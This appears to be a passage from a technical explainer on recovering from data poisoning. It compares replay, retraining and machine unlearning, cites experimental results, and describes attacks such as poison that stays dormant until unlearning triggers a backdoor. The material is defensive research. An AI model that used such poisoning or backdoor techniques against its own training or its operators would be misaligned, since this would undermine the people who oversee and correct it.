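With nightly updates and one-hour replays, the spam filter would catch up in about 31 hours. A model updated every five hours would need 25 days if each replay took four hours, and would never catch up if each took five. The operator could save time by combining the cleaned batches into one larger update, but the result might differ from applying them in their original sequence.

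Replay can't fully recreate what would have happened without the attack, because users reacted to the poisoned model. If the filter wrongly delivered the fake pharmacy's advertisements, some users will have reported them, and those reports are now part of the honest feedback. The problem is greater for a model like Composer, which learns from conversations with its own earlier versions. After a rollback, the logged conversations would come from versions the operator has just rejected.

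The operator can replay training from the old version only if the logged data also survives. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days and discovers the attack on day 45, the early batches are missing and a full replay is impossible. Losing the old version is even worse, because the operator would have to retrain from the original data or from a still older version. Saved versions take comparatively little storage. A language model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so 30 versions would need 480 GB. Keeping the logs is harder to justify, because they contain users' data.

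Both retraining and replay can fail if the investigator misses some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that, in experiments with 1% of the training data manipulated, retraining without 80% of the manipulated records wasn't enough to remove their effects. In the spam example, finding 80% of the false labels would leave 600 in the data. An operator who is unsure which records are poisoned may do better to exclude too many, such as all feedback from accounts opened in the month before the attack.

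### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never been trained on certain records, with much less computation than retraining. Developers are interested in them mainly because privacy laws can require companies to delete a person's data. After a poisoning attack, unlearning would let an operator repair the current version directly and avoid 30 replays.

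Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. None consistently matched retraining from scratch, even though the task was easier than it would be in practice. Each method received a list of exactly which records were poisoned and could use up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

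In one test, they poisoned 1,250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retrain without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continue training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which uses the original model as a teacher | 84.2% |
| Continue training only the last layers | 63.8% |
| Reset the last layers and retrain them | 43.3% |
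| Reverse the training on the poisoned pictures | 10.0% |

Continuing to train on clean data recovered most of the lost accuracy, but three of the methods left the classifier worse than before. An accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing among ten categories.

Continued training typically failed against targeted attacks, even when the model's overall accuracy looked good. Success on one kind of model didn't reliably predict success on another. Reversing the training on poisoned records reduced the effects of targeted poisoning in the image classifier, but didn't help the language model in the same way.

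Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. In their experiments with simpler models, poisoned records moved the weights further than the same number of ordinary records, so undoing the change takes more computation. The poison also seems to move the weights in directions that clean data hardly affects, in which case further training on clean data wouldn't move them back.

Developers often check unlearning by running membership inference on the deleted records, and most of the eight methods looked successful by that test. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a more sensitive one. Before training, they added known random noise $\xi$ to some records. Afterwards, they measured how the model's error on each original record responds to small changes in the input, which gives a vector $g$, and calculated

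$$I = \frac{\langle g, \xi\rangle}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model has completely forgotten the altered records, the values of $I$ average about zero. None of the methods fully passed. An operator could add a few records like this to its own training data and use them to check an unlearning method before relying on it in an emergency.

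Results for simple attacks are more encouraging. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that SSD, a method that weakens the weights most closely associated with the unwanted data, could remove a basic patch backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the poisoned records. Unlearning can sometimes succeed, then, where retraining on incomplete information fails. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved SSD for cases like this, reducing the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, SSD was among the methods that failed to remove the targeted poison from Pawelczyk and colleagues' image classifier.

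*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, likewise found that results varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled records but not when removing 5,000. For now, an operator who has the old version and the logs should prefer replay. Unlearning may still serve as a temporary repair if tests on the attacker's known inputs show that it worked.

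Unlearning can also give attackers new opportunities. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can supply data designed to make its later removal slow and expensive. A more serious risk is that a deletion request can activate an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues described poison that has little effect until the operator removes other records that were concealing it. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) demonstrated this with a backdoor in image classifiers that stayed dormant until unlearning and then became strongly active. The attack worked with several unlearning methods.

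An operator who honours deletion requests should therefore treat each round of deletions as another update, with its own lineage entry and tests. Privacy law may limit how long the operator can keep the deleted records, but a log of which accounts made requests, and when, could still reveal a coordinated group. The operator should keep the pre-deletion model for as long as the law allows, in case the new one is faulty.
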